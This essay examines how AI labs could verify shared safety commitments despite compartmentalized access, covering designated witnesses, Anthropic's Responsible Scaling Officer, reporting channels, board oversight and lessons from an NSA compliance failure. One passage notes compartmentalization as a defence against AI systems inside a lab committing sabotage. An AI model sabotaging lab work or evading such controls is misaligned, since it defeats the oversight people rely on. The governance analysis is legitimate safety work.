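# Compliance officers with access to every compartment as witnesses at AI labs

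## Why divided access creates a need for designated witnesses

A designated witness at an AI company is someone whose job includes seeing whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting any breach. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, make many safety promises independently, but some promises are worth much more if competitors make them too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others keep training, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore makes a few of its commitments depend on what its competitors do, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions hold.

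A shared commitment is a safety promise that two or more developers make to one another or in common. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed one in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text), and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The proposal doesn't give a figure for the first limit or a method for checking that a developer has stayed below it. A rival deciding whether to hold back would want to hear from someone inside the other lab who had checked. Where most technical staff can see most of the work, almost any of them could do this. Labs are moving away from such broad access, mostly for good reasons.

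### Compartments and why labs build them

A compartment is a body of company information open only to named people who need it for their work. At OpenAI, dividing information this way is called "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reported that employees could access only the projects they were cleared for. While the company was building its o1 model, codenamed "Strawberry", staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* added in July 2025 that the system separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed their collaboration.

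In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the security it intended to build for more dangerous models. The plan included several clearance levels, a classification of data, and permissions set by role, covering areas such as training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run). "Multi-tier compartmentalization" by type of asset would limit how far an attacker or a disloyal employee could reach from any one point of entry. Access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, would be temporary and would require a justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic said that many of the measures in the plan were already in place but did not specify which.

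Later documents show that the clearance levels exist and that access has narrowed. Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and what limits the danger. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees "more broadly" read the passages it had cut from one public risk report. Until July 2026, the RSP required the company to share the unredacted reports with all "regular-clearance" staff. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted text. Anthropic explains that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and so sensitive that it merits "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. Even the employees who receive the unredacted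 text see only a finished report, whose drafters chose what to include, and the information withheld from everyone else can be essential to judging the risk.

OpenAI has restricted internal access less than the reports of tenting suggest. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in November 2026, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It seems that an ordinary OpenAI engineer could see a good deal, though probably not the parts a rival would most want to know about. The company is now tightening security further.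 One of the newspaper's sources said that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

The most obvious reason to divide access is theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the weights as the essence of a model's intelligence and capability, and security controls as the means of preventing their theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the cost of training it. Ideas can leak too, without a large file transfer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room; according to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits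 to Saudi Arabia. The Indian Express reports both cases, along with a 2023 breach in which an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he reached only the chat channels open to the whole company, which supports the case for keeping sensitive information in compartments.

There is also a safety argument for compartments, which complicates any proposal to remove them. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry use internal compartmentalization to deny AI systems working inside a lab the opportunity for sabotage. For models that could automate AI research itself, it recommends compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on use. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic left protection against sophisticated insiders out of the security standard it was preparing to apply, because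 it judged that its models' capabilities did not warrant that protection. Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations if its rivals do not. As models become more capable, the case for dividing access grows stronger, and a shared commitment would matter more.

### What a witness has to do

Before anyone outside a lab can rely on its word, somebody inside has to get through five steps.

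1. The witness has access to the records or systems in which a breach would show.
2. The witness looks. A right of entry that nobody uses detects nothing, and neither does a visit after the logs are gone.
3. The witness recognises a breach on seeing one, which takes technical skill and a precise idea of what the commitment forbids.
4. The witness reports it to someone who can act on it.
5. The people who receive the report believe it, including a competitor with every reason for doubt.

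All five steps must succeed, so small chances of failure compound. If a witness has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones, only about 59% of breaches will reach an audience that believes they happened (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

A witness needs to have seen only one telling document to say that a breach happened, but must have seen everywhere a breach could be to say that none did. A shared commitment depends mainly on the second kind of testimony, since most of the time a rival needs to hear that the other side is still keeping its word. Silence from the staff can substitute for that testimony when thousands of people could have noticed a violation, but it is much weaker evidence in a company with divided access, where fewer people could have noticed one.

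### An invented case: a cap on training compute

Suppose two labs promise each other not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, counted across all stages of training. One of them then trains a model in two stages, using 6 × 10²⁶ operations on its own machines and then another 6 × 10²⁶ on rented ones. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷, which is 20% over the cap. Three teams keep the relevant records, each in its own compartment.

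| Team | What its records show | What its members can truthfully say | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | One job of 6 × 10²⁶ operations on the lab's own machines, under a code name | No job on our machines passed the cap | That training continued elsewhere |
| Finance | An invoice for rented chips, enough for another 6 × 10²⁶ operations | We paid for research capacity, within budget | What the chips were doing |
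| Research | One model, trained in two stages | We built a single model and saw no sign of a breach | The size of either stage |

The breach appears only when one person compares the job log, the invoice and the model's history, which the compartments exist to prevent. Everyone in the table is honest and careful, but they have no reason to ask for the other records because nothing in their own looks wrong. An investigator could collect a true sworn statement from every one of them, and any number of similar statements, and still have no evidence that the lab kept its promise.

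Perhaps an executive planned the two stages and knows the total, but that executive is the person whose word a rival has least reason to accept. Or perhaps nobody planned it and each of the two project leaders thought the other was counting, in which case no one at the company knows the total.

Finance probably could not tell from the lab's total spending whether it had carried out a forbidden run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them. It also cites an estimate that 44% of the company's computing went on inference, the running of finished models for users, which left the rest for both training and experiments. A lab with that many chips could carry out a forbidden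 run or stay well below the cap, and its bill for chips would be much the same.

The division of records in the example is invented, but labs do guard facts of this sort. Anthropic names a model's "architecture, cost, or size" among the proprietary details that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may not disclose. Checking a cap on perplexity would take fewer records than checking a cap on compute, since a model's score comes from one test on one set of data. But a witness would still have to know which model the lab had tested, and whether it had a better one in a compartment nobody had mentioned.

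That last possibility explains why access has to be complete. All-compartment access means the right and the practical ability to enter every compartment, including ones the holder has not been told about. An officer who can see the cluster's logs and the research team's files but not the rented machines will count 6 × 10²⁶ operations and report in good faith that the lab is well within its limit.

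### Seeing, deciding and auditing

The people who decide what is safe at a lab have a different job from a witness. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group at the company may review decisions about whether a model's protections suffice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the RSP, make the final call on risk assessments. These people weigh dangers against benefits. They would ask whether the invented cap of 10²⁷ is sensible and whether a slightly larger run would do any harm. A witness only has to determine whether the run exceeded the cap, which even someone who thinks the cap is foolish can do well, but which a person who approved the run is badly placed to do.

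About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review is useful because missing forms are often an early sign of trouble. But in the compute case, the reviewer would probably find that all three teams had filed properly signed forms on time, and the lab would pass.

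### Three remedies, and how they can fail

One remedy is to keep or restore broad visibility, so that many ordinary employees can see enough to recognise a breach. This needs no special office, and a company would find it hard to silence everyone. The drawback, which OpenAI experienced in 2023, is that a single thief or disloyal colleague can take whatever all employees can read.

A lab can instead keep its compartments and give a few officers access to all of them, along with a duty to report. This exposes secrets to perhaps five people instead of five thousand. But the check then depends entirely on those five, and it is unclear whether they can detect as much as a large staff would.

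The remaining option is to bring in embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside body but work inside a lab with an employee's access to its internal systems. A rival may find such evaluators easier to believe, since the lab does not pay or promote them. Labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) describes talks about having lab employees watch the evaluators and about barring evaluators from serving at two labs at once. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's agreement with the evaluation nonprofit METR, for example, excludes model architectures.

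All three can fail through capture or through pressure, and the two call for different defences. Capture is the gradual process by which an overseer comes to share the interests or outlook of those overseen. It requires no bad intent, and the captured person may not notice it. It undermines looking and recognising, because the officer stops visiting the awkward compartment or comes to see a breach as a technicality. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are an example of how to guard against capture. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family member, partner or housemate who works there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. An officer employed by the lab would not meet the condition on financial interest.

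Pressure consists of threats, rewards or obstruction aimed at changing what an overseer looks at or reports. It is deliberate, so it can leave evidence, but outsiders may struggle to tell it from ordinary discipline. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. The published facts do not settle whose account is right,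 but the possibility that the researchers' account is true may be enough to deter an OpenAI employee who notices something odd in a training log from reporting it.

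## How AI labs assign the role today

The closest thing to a designated witness at a large AI lab is probably Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The company committed to appointing one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, still named Kaplan as the RSO in its analysis of a company policy from December 2025. The RSP doesn't name the holder, set a term of office or specify who appoints and removes the RSO.

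Version 3.4 of the RSP gives the RSO at least six duties:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
5. Receive and address reports of potential noncompliance.
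6. Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Receiving reports is a witness's work, and overseeing implementation is close to it, but the RSO's other duties make the officer one of the people a witness would have to check. After the RSO and the chief executive approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers already create.

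The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that investors ask how the company would settle disputes among management, the board and the trust, and who ensures that required approvals come before a release. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a safeguard to record their name and reasons in advance. That record would help a witness a great deal, because the dispute would be about whether a document exists rather than what executives intended.

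### One person who decides, interprets and hears complaints

Events in November 2026 show how much can depend on the RSO's reading of the policy. Anthropic promises a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model if the report's public version omits information important for judging the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. The company can meet that threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded in the published safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this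 model did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But they allow two readings of the promise. Anthropic's next heavily redacted Risk Report needs an outside reviewer if the company's announcement is enough to trigger the promise, but may not need one if only a finding about a particular model does. Anthropic may well take the stricter reading or commission a review anyway, and the trust can request one either way. Still, the RSO makes the judgment call, approves the report and is one of the people an employee would complain to if they thought the call was wrong.

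Labs have good reasons to combine these duties in one post. An officer who approves deployments gets the evidence early and has the standing to demand more. A chief science officer can recognise a technical breach that a lawyer would miss. An officer with authority over releases can also act on a breach the same day, while a witness without that authority would have to persuade somebody else. In a fast-growing company, people might forget to invite that witness to important meetings.

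The objection is that the officer judges their own work. An RSO who approved a deployment on a weak risk assessment has a reason to find the assessment adequate when an employee complains about it. They can also avoid declaring a breach, without lying, by interpreting the rule to permit what happened or by proposing a new rule.

Anthropic's own record shows how hard it can be to tell an honest correction from a convenient one. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four shortfalls:

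- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause arguably required.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish a sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable, and it deserves some credit for publishing lapses that outsiders could hardly have found. But in three of the four cases it also changed the policy: it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity, and noted in the new text that it could not yet measure the margin with confidence. Each change may have been an improvement, but a rival that had relied on the original promise would have wanted confirmation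 from someone who had no part in writing the new one.

Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so anyone certifying that the company kept its promises over six months would have to state which version applied on which day. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

It makes sense for the person who approves a deployment to interpret the policy beforehand, because somebody has to decide and that person knows the facts. Someone who had no part in the decision should judge afterwards whether the company followed the policy. Several other industries restrict combining duties like these. Anthropic could split the post this way without building a large department. The RSO would keep the approvals and the drafting, and a second officer would receive complaints and rule on past conduct.

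### No written right to enter every compartment

Nothing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer access to every compartment. Kaplan presumably sees a great deal because he is also a co-founder and chief science officer. A successor hired from outside who held only this role could not cite any clause in the policy if a project leader refused to open a folder.

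Of the RSO's listed duties, reviewing major contracts comes closest to a right to see particular documents. In the hypothetical compute cap case, the RSO might see the contract for the rented machines if "major contracts" includes purchases of computing, but the policy's only example is deployment partnerships. The RSO would still need the job logs and the model's history, and none of the listed duties guarantees access to either.

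A separate Anthropic plan could eventually supply much of what is missing. The company intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would gather logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and use AI to search them for problems. The problems it mentions include security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from the published constitution for its models, but not breaches of the RSP or of a shared commitment. The plan also leaves open who may search the logs. A lab that built such a system could give its designated witness the right to run any search and a way to check that every project's logs are included.

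### The path of a noncompliance report

An RSO who cannot see everything depends on employees to report what they see. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on noncompliance reports, and it published the policy in March. Suppose an engineer there works with an internal model that does large-scale research without human direction. The RSP requires each Risk Report to cover any such model in use on the report's coverage date. The engineer reads the latest report and finds no mention of the model.

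1. **Informal contact.** She can first ask whether the omission would be a violation, without filing anything. The explanation may be innocent. The coverage date can fall up to 30 days before publication, so the model may have come into use too late. Or the passage may be missing only from the version she is cleared to read.
2. **Formal report.** She can report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The RSP guarantees a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.
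3. **Triage.** A team called Integrity and Compliance sorts the report and determines how to handle it.
4. **Investigation.** Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and its findings. The RSP does not set a deadline.
5. **Notice to the board.** The board receives quarterly updates on reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also inform the public.

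The quarterly update may be more valuable than prompt notice, because it includes complaints the company dismissed. A director who sees similar complaints dismissed three quarters in a row can ask why. Prompt notice depends on two findings by the company itself, so directors might not hear of a serious report for up to three months. In the engineer's case, the model could keep doing research during that time.

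The policy also asks employees to leave sensitive technical details out of their reports. This is sensible, since an email inbox or a hotline is a poor place for a lab's training secrets, but it makes the investigator's access more important. If the engineer writes only that "a research model is missing", the investigator has to find out which one. An investigator without clearance for that compartment would have to ask the team that runs the model, which warns the team and lets it choose what to show. It would be better for the reporter to name the document or system that holds the evidence and leave out its contents. An investigator with access to every compartment could then retrieve it without asking the team.

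The RSO had a larger role in the December 2025 version. As AIWI described it, employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial service, and their reports went to the RSO. Anthropic says the 2026 version added reporting channels, introduced the informal route and aligned the process with version 3.0 of the RSP. The most useful difference is probably that Integrity and Compliance sorts the reports, because the first person to read a complaint is less likely to have approved the conduct at issue.

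Informal inquiries to the compliance team are useful at a company with compartments, where an employee often cannot tell whether what she has seen is a breach. But a discouraging answer can end the matter before anyone writes it down. The team could guard against this by reporting the number of informal inquiries, and the subject of each, in the quarterly update.

For shared commitments, the main weakness is the scope of the process. AIWI stresses that the December policy covered only suspected breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. The process would therefore not cover a promise to a rival that was not written into the RSP. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include other internal channels for raising AI-safety concerns, but the quarterly updates that the RSP guarantees are about noncompliance with the RSP. A lab that joins a shared commitment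 should write it into whichever policy its reporting process covers. Otherwise, an employee who reports a clear breach of the commitment could be correctly told that it does not violate the policy.

### Complaints about the officer

When a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The RSP doesn't settle whether "conduct" includes every decision the RSO approved or only personal misconduct. The engineer's complaint is about a model missing from the Risk Report, and she might not mention the RSO at all, but the RSO approved that report. Most serious complaints would go to a board member under the broad reading, but very few would under the narrow one. The RSO is also the person who makes judgment calls about what the RSP means.

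The director who receives such a complaint need not be independent, either. Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. She is a co-founder, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Either would be a better recipient than a co-founder for a complaint about another co-founder. The RSP also has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the RSO's biggest decisions.

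Whether directors can act on a complaint depends partly on who can replace them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If Kaplan is still the RSO, he belongs to the group that holds most of the votes for some of the directors who might hear a complaint about him. The trust could counter the founders' influence through the majority it elects, but the trustees would first have to learn of the complaint. Under the RSP, the quarterly updates on complaints go only to the board.

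### The 200 readers of the full Risk Report

Anthropic's staff can also catch an error by reading what the RSO approved. The company expects the 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted Risk Report to speak up if the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the risk.

This check is most useful if some of the 200 readers know facts that would contradict the report. Suppose five people at a company of 5,000 know that a statement in its report is false. If the company chose the 200 readers at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). If 20 people knew, the chance would be about 56%.

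No company would choose readers at random, and the RSP does not explain how Anthropic chooses them. Senior engineers drawn from every compartment would do better than these figures suggest, while managers who had helped draft the report would do worse. In the compute case, only a reader who knew about the rented machines would object to a report that counted only the lab's own machines. Requiring the 200 readers to include someone from each compartment whose records the report relies on would probably help more than adding another hundred.

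### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI gives its strongest published oversight powers to a committee of directors instead of a single officer. In October 2025, when the company reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require more safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors received.

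This keeps the committee further from management than Anthropic's RSO, who is part of it. The undertakings are also harder to drop than a voluntary policy, because OpenAI made them to two law-enforcement officials. But the committee has weaker access than an officer who works in the building. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, let the committee demand reports and information from the company's leaders. That right is strong only when the directors know what to ask for. They could request the total compute behind a named model, for example, but not information about a model they had never heard of.

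Employees have a separate way to report concerns. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors in March 2024. Under the 2025 framework, any employee could report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promised to track and investigate these reports. The process resembles Anthropic's and is also limited by compartments, because employees can report only what they can see.

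### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs have published less about who checks whom, and most of it concerns how decisions are made. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, to review its response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team reviews the assessment of a model's remaining risks, then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular dangers, and lets staff report departures from the framework anonymously.

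| Lab | Who sees | Who reports to whom | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The RSO sees risk assessments, major contracts and noncompliance reports | The RSO and chief executive send Risk Reports to the board and the trust; the board gets quarterly updates on complaints | Not stated for the RSO; the trust can remove a majority of directors |
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee sees what it requests and what management sends | Company leaders report to the committee, which belongs to the foundation | The foundation's board |
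| Google DeepMind | Internal councils see evaluations and response plans | Safety and product teams report to the councils | Not stated in the framework |
| Meta | A leadership team sees the assessment of remaining risk | Research and product teams report to the leadership team | Not stated in the framework |
| xAI | Each risk owner sees an assigned area of risk | Staff can report departures from the framework anonymously | Not stated in the framework |

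These arrangements are better suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release than to telling a competitor that the lab has kept a promise. An xAI risk owner responsible for, say, biological weapons risks might never see the records of a training run that broke a compute cap. Where a framework has no rule on removing the person in the role, an outsider has to assume that the chief executive can replace anyone who gives an unwelcome answer.

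### The White House Accord

All five companies have since accepted a common outline, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for each company to have an internal team that checks its controls, an independent committee of the board and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

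The internal team could come closer to a designated witness than any post in the table if its members check controls that other people designed and approved. But a team that checks only whether controls work will have the same weakness as Anthropic's annual procedural review. In the compute case, it would pass a lab that had broken its commitment but had its paperwork in order. To find the breach, the team would need instructions to check whether the lab had kept its commitment.

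The board committee would add most at companies that have nothing like it. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety committees of directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so nominally independent directors would serve only as long as he wanted them to. Even directors with secure seats have limited time. Narasimhan runs a large drug company and cannot spend his weeks reading Anthropic's training logs, so what he knows about a possible breach will depend largely on who summarizes it for him. The directors will read the internal team's full findings if the team sends them straight to the committee, rather than through the chief executive or the RSO, who are under review and would edit them first.

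## Giving officers access to every compartment and testing that it is complete

The internal team that the White House accord calls for can report only what its members can see, and very few published proposals would let anyone at an AI lab see everything. The closest concern internal audit, a function long established in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI labs should have such auditors too. A chief auditor would tell the board how far to trust the executives' reports. The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab was following its safety framework in practice or only completing the paperwork. Schuett also warned that senior management can capture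 the function, and he left most of the practical set-up open.

Professional standards call for internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need, but at an AI lab this could expose model weights and training methods. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests tiered access. Generalist auditors would read policies and finance records through ordinary company systems, while technical specialists would examine weights and security incidents in a sealed environment. A lab that also hired outside specialists could reserve the most sensitive material for its chief auditor, who would then have access to nearly every compartment.

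Even so, the auditors would follow a plan that ranks parts of the company by risk, so they could miss a forbidden training run in a compartment that nobody had rated or that the planners didn't know existed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) would give selected, security-cleared staff full access to a lab's internal AI systems, but not to its records. None of these works appears to propose an officer who can enter every compartment and must report broken promises to other labs. Most labs have not even promised ordinary internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit.

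### What the NSA found when it mapped its own system

Intelligence agencies have used compartments much longer than AI labs have, and one agency has documented how its overseers lost sight of a whole system. From May 2006, a secret court allowed the US National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone records in bulk, showing who called whom and when but not what they said. Analysts were allowed to search the archive only by starting from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. An automated system also compared incoming records with an alert list of phone numbers, and the NSA told the court that every number on that list had passed the same test. But only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had passed, according to a declaration by the agency's director, Keith Alexander, accompanying the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009).

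By Alexander's account, nobody meant to deceive the court. The court's order restricted access to "archived data", and staff thought this excluded records that had not yet reached the archive. The lawyer who drafted the first report to the court misunderstood the alert list, though he asked colleagues to check that everything he had written was true. The main reviewer from the signals-intelligence staff thought the lawyer's description was legally correct. Alexander listed eleven people who knew, or may have known, what the alert list contained. Five of them were on the distribution list for the reports that described it wrongly.

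Alexander also wrote that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. He signed this in February 2009, before the review he had ordered was finished. The final review, which the NSA (2009) dated June 25, gave a slightly different cause, that technical, legal, operational and oversight staff lacked a shared understanding of the whole program. The difference matters for a lab because an officer who understands every system will still miss a breach if the engineers and lawyers read the commitment differently and nobody tells the officer which reading is right.

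The reviewers drew a diagram of the whole system, divided it into 8 major components and 248 smaller ones, and compared them with 93 requirements taken from court papers. They found nine new areas of concern. One was that the NSA's oversight office had never audited a database of phone records before 2009 because it did not know the database existed.

The Week's *Can the NSA know what it's actually doing?* reports that the agency then began to overhaul its compliance procedures and management structure. It also reportedly created the post of compliance director. But in September 2009 the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the court case. The NSA was investigating itself, and it described its failures as accidental. The case is therefore good evidence of how honest people lose track of a complicated system,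 but much weaker evidence about people who are hiding something.

### A register of every compartment

An officer first needs a register of every compartment. Each entry would give the compartment's code name, purpose, leader and members, and the systems that hold its files and run its computing jobs. Project leaders could supply the entries quickly, but they might forget a compartment or leave one out. It would be safer to build the register from systems the leaders don't control, such as the software that grants permissions, the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips, and the purchasing ledger. Every invoice for computing should then match a registered project and a job log. In the invented case about compute, the invoice for rented chips would match no job log on the cluster, so the officer would know to ask about it before hearing of a second training stage.

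The register also has to include copies. The NSA reviewers found that technical staff had copied phone records into shared directories on a server that about 170 people could use. They also found search results in a database open to about 200 analysts at other agencies. In 2008 the NSA had disabled the button those analysts used to reach the database, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in. An officer should therefore test what an account can open instead of relying on a list of permissions.

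Comparing two lists compiled separately gives a rough estimate of how many compartments are missing from both. Suppose the security team finds 40 compartments by looking at permissions, the finance team finds 36 by looking at spending, and 32 are on both lists. Security has found 32 of finance's 36. If it found the same share of all compartments, the company has about 45 (40 × 36 / 32). The two lists together contain 44, so one is probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a compartment's chance of being on the other. Someone who hides a compartment would try to keep it off both, so 45 is better treated as a minimum.

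A register goes out of date as soon as someone starts a new project. The US Defense Department has the same problem with special access programs, which restrict secret information to named people in addition to requiring the usual clearances. Federal law bars the department from starting one until it has notified the congressional defence committees and 30 days have passed. For the most restricted programs, the Secretary of Defense may withhold sensitive details from the full committees but must still give them to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

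An AI lab would not accept a 30-day wait for every project. Instead, the software that creates a new permission group could notify the office immediately, and the scheduler could be set not to allocate chips to any project without a register number. The NSA's review report of June 2009 describes a similar arrangement, in which the oversight office was notified each time anyone's permission to use the phone records changed. Advance notice would give the office time to object, but it might also tempt a hurried project leader to start the work inside an existing compartment. Immediate notice seems better for a lab, as long as the office can enter the new compartment on its first day.

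### Reading the records

An officer checking a limit on training needs at least four kinds of primary record: compute allocations, training logs, deployment approvals and spending records. Policies and organisation charts are easier to share, but Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who see only such documents can judge whether a control is well designed, not whether anyone uses it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's written procedures.

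A lab can give the officer standing access or require a request for each record. Requests limit what a thief can take with a stolen password, and they leave a log of each visit. But they also alert the team, and they help only an officer who already knows what to ask for. A reasonable compromise is standing access to the register and the four kinds of record, plus temporary access to everything else, which the officer could open alone by entering a reason. Anthropic planned to require a second employee's approval for access to model weights. That makes sense for engineers, but an officer should not need such approval, because the approver might work on the project under examination.

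Another choice is between reading records and being briefed on them. An engineer can explain in ten minutes what an outsider might not work out from the logs in a day. The NSA case offers some support for both, because overseers learned where to look through conversation but needed logs to establish what had happened. Justice Department lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions without any sign that the alert list came up as a problem. At the next session, in January 2009, they asked how the alerts worked, and the answer made them suspect that the court had been misinformed. The oversight office likewise learned of the unaudited database by talking to analysts. The database had logged their searches since 2006, so the office could check a sample, and it found no improper ones.

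The logs help only if they still exist when the officer arrives. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company deletes incident data on its normal schedule before anyone investigates. An officer should be able to suspend deletion in any compartment without explaining why to the people who work there.

A small office can't read everything it has access to. The sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to checking a lab's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to its safety classifiers and 80 to its response to incidents. Five officers with 200 working days each could complete about ten audits of that size in a year. They should choose some compartments at random, so that no project leader can count on being skipped as a low priority.

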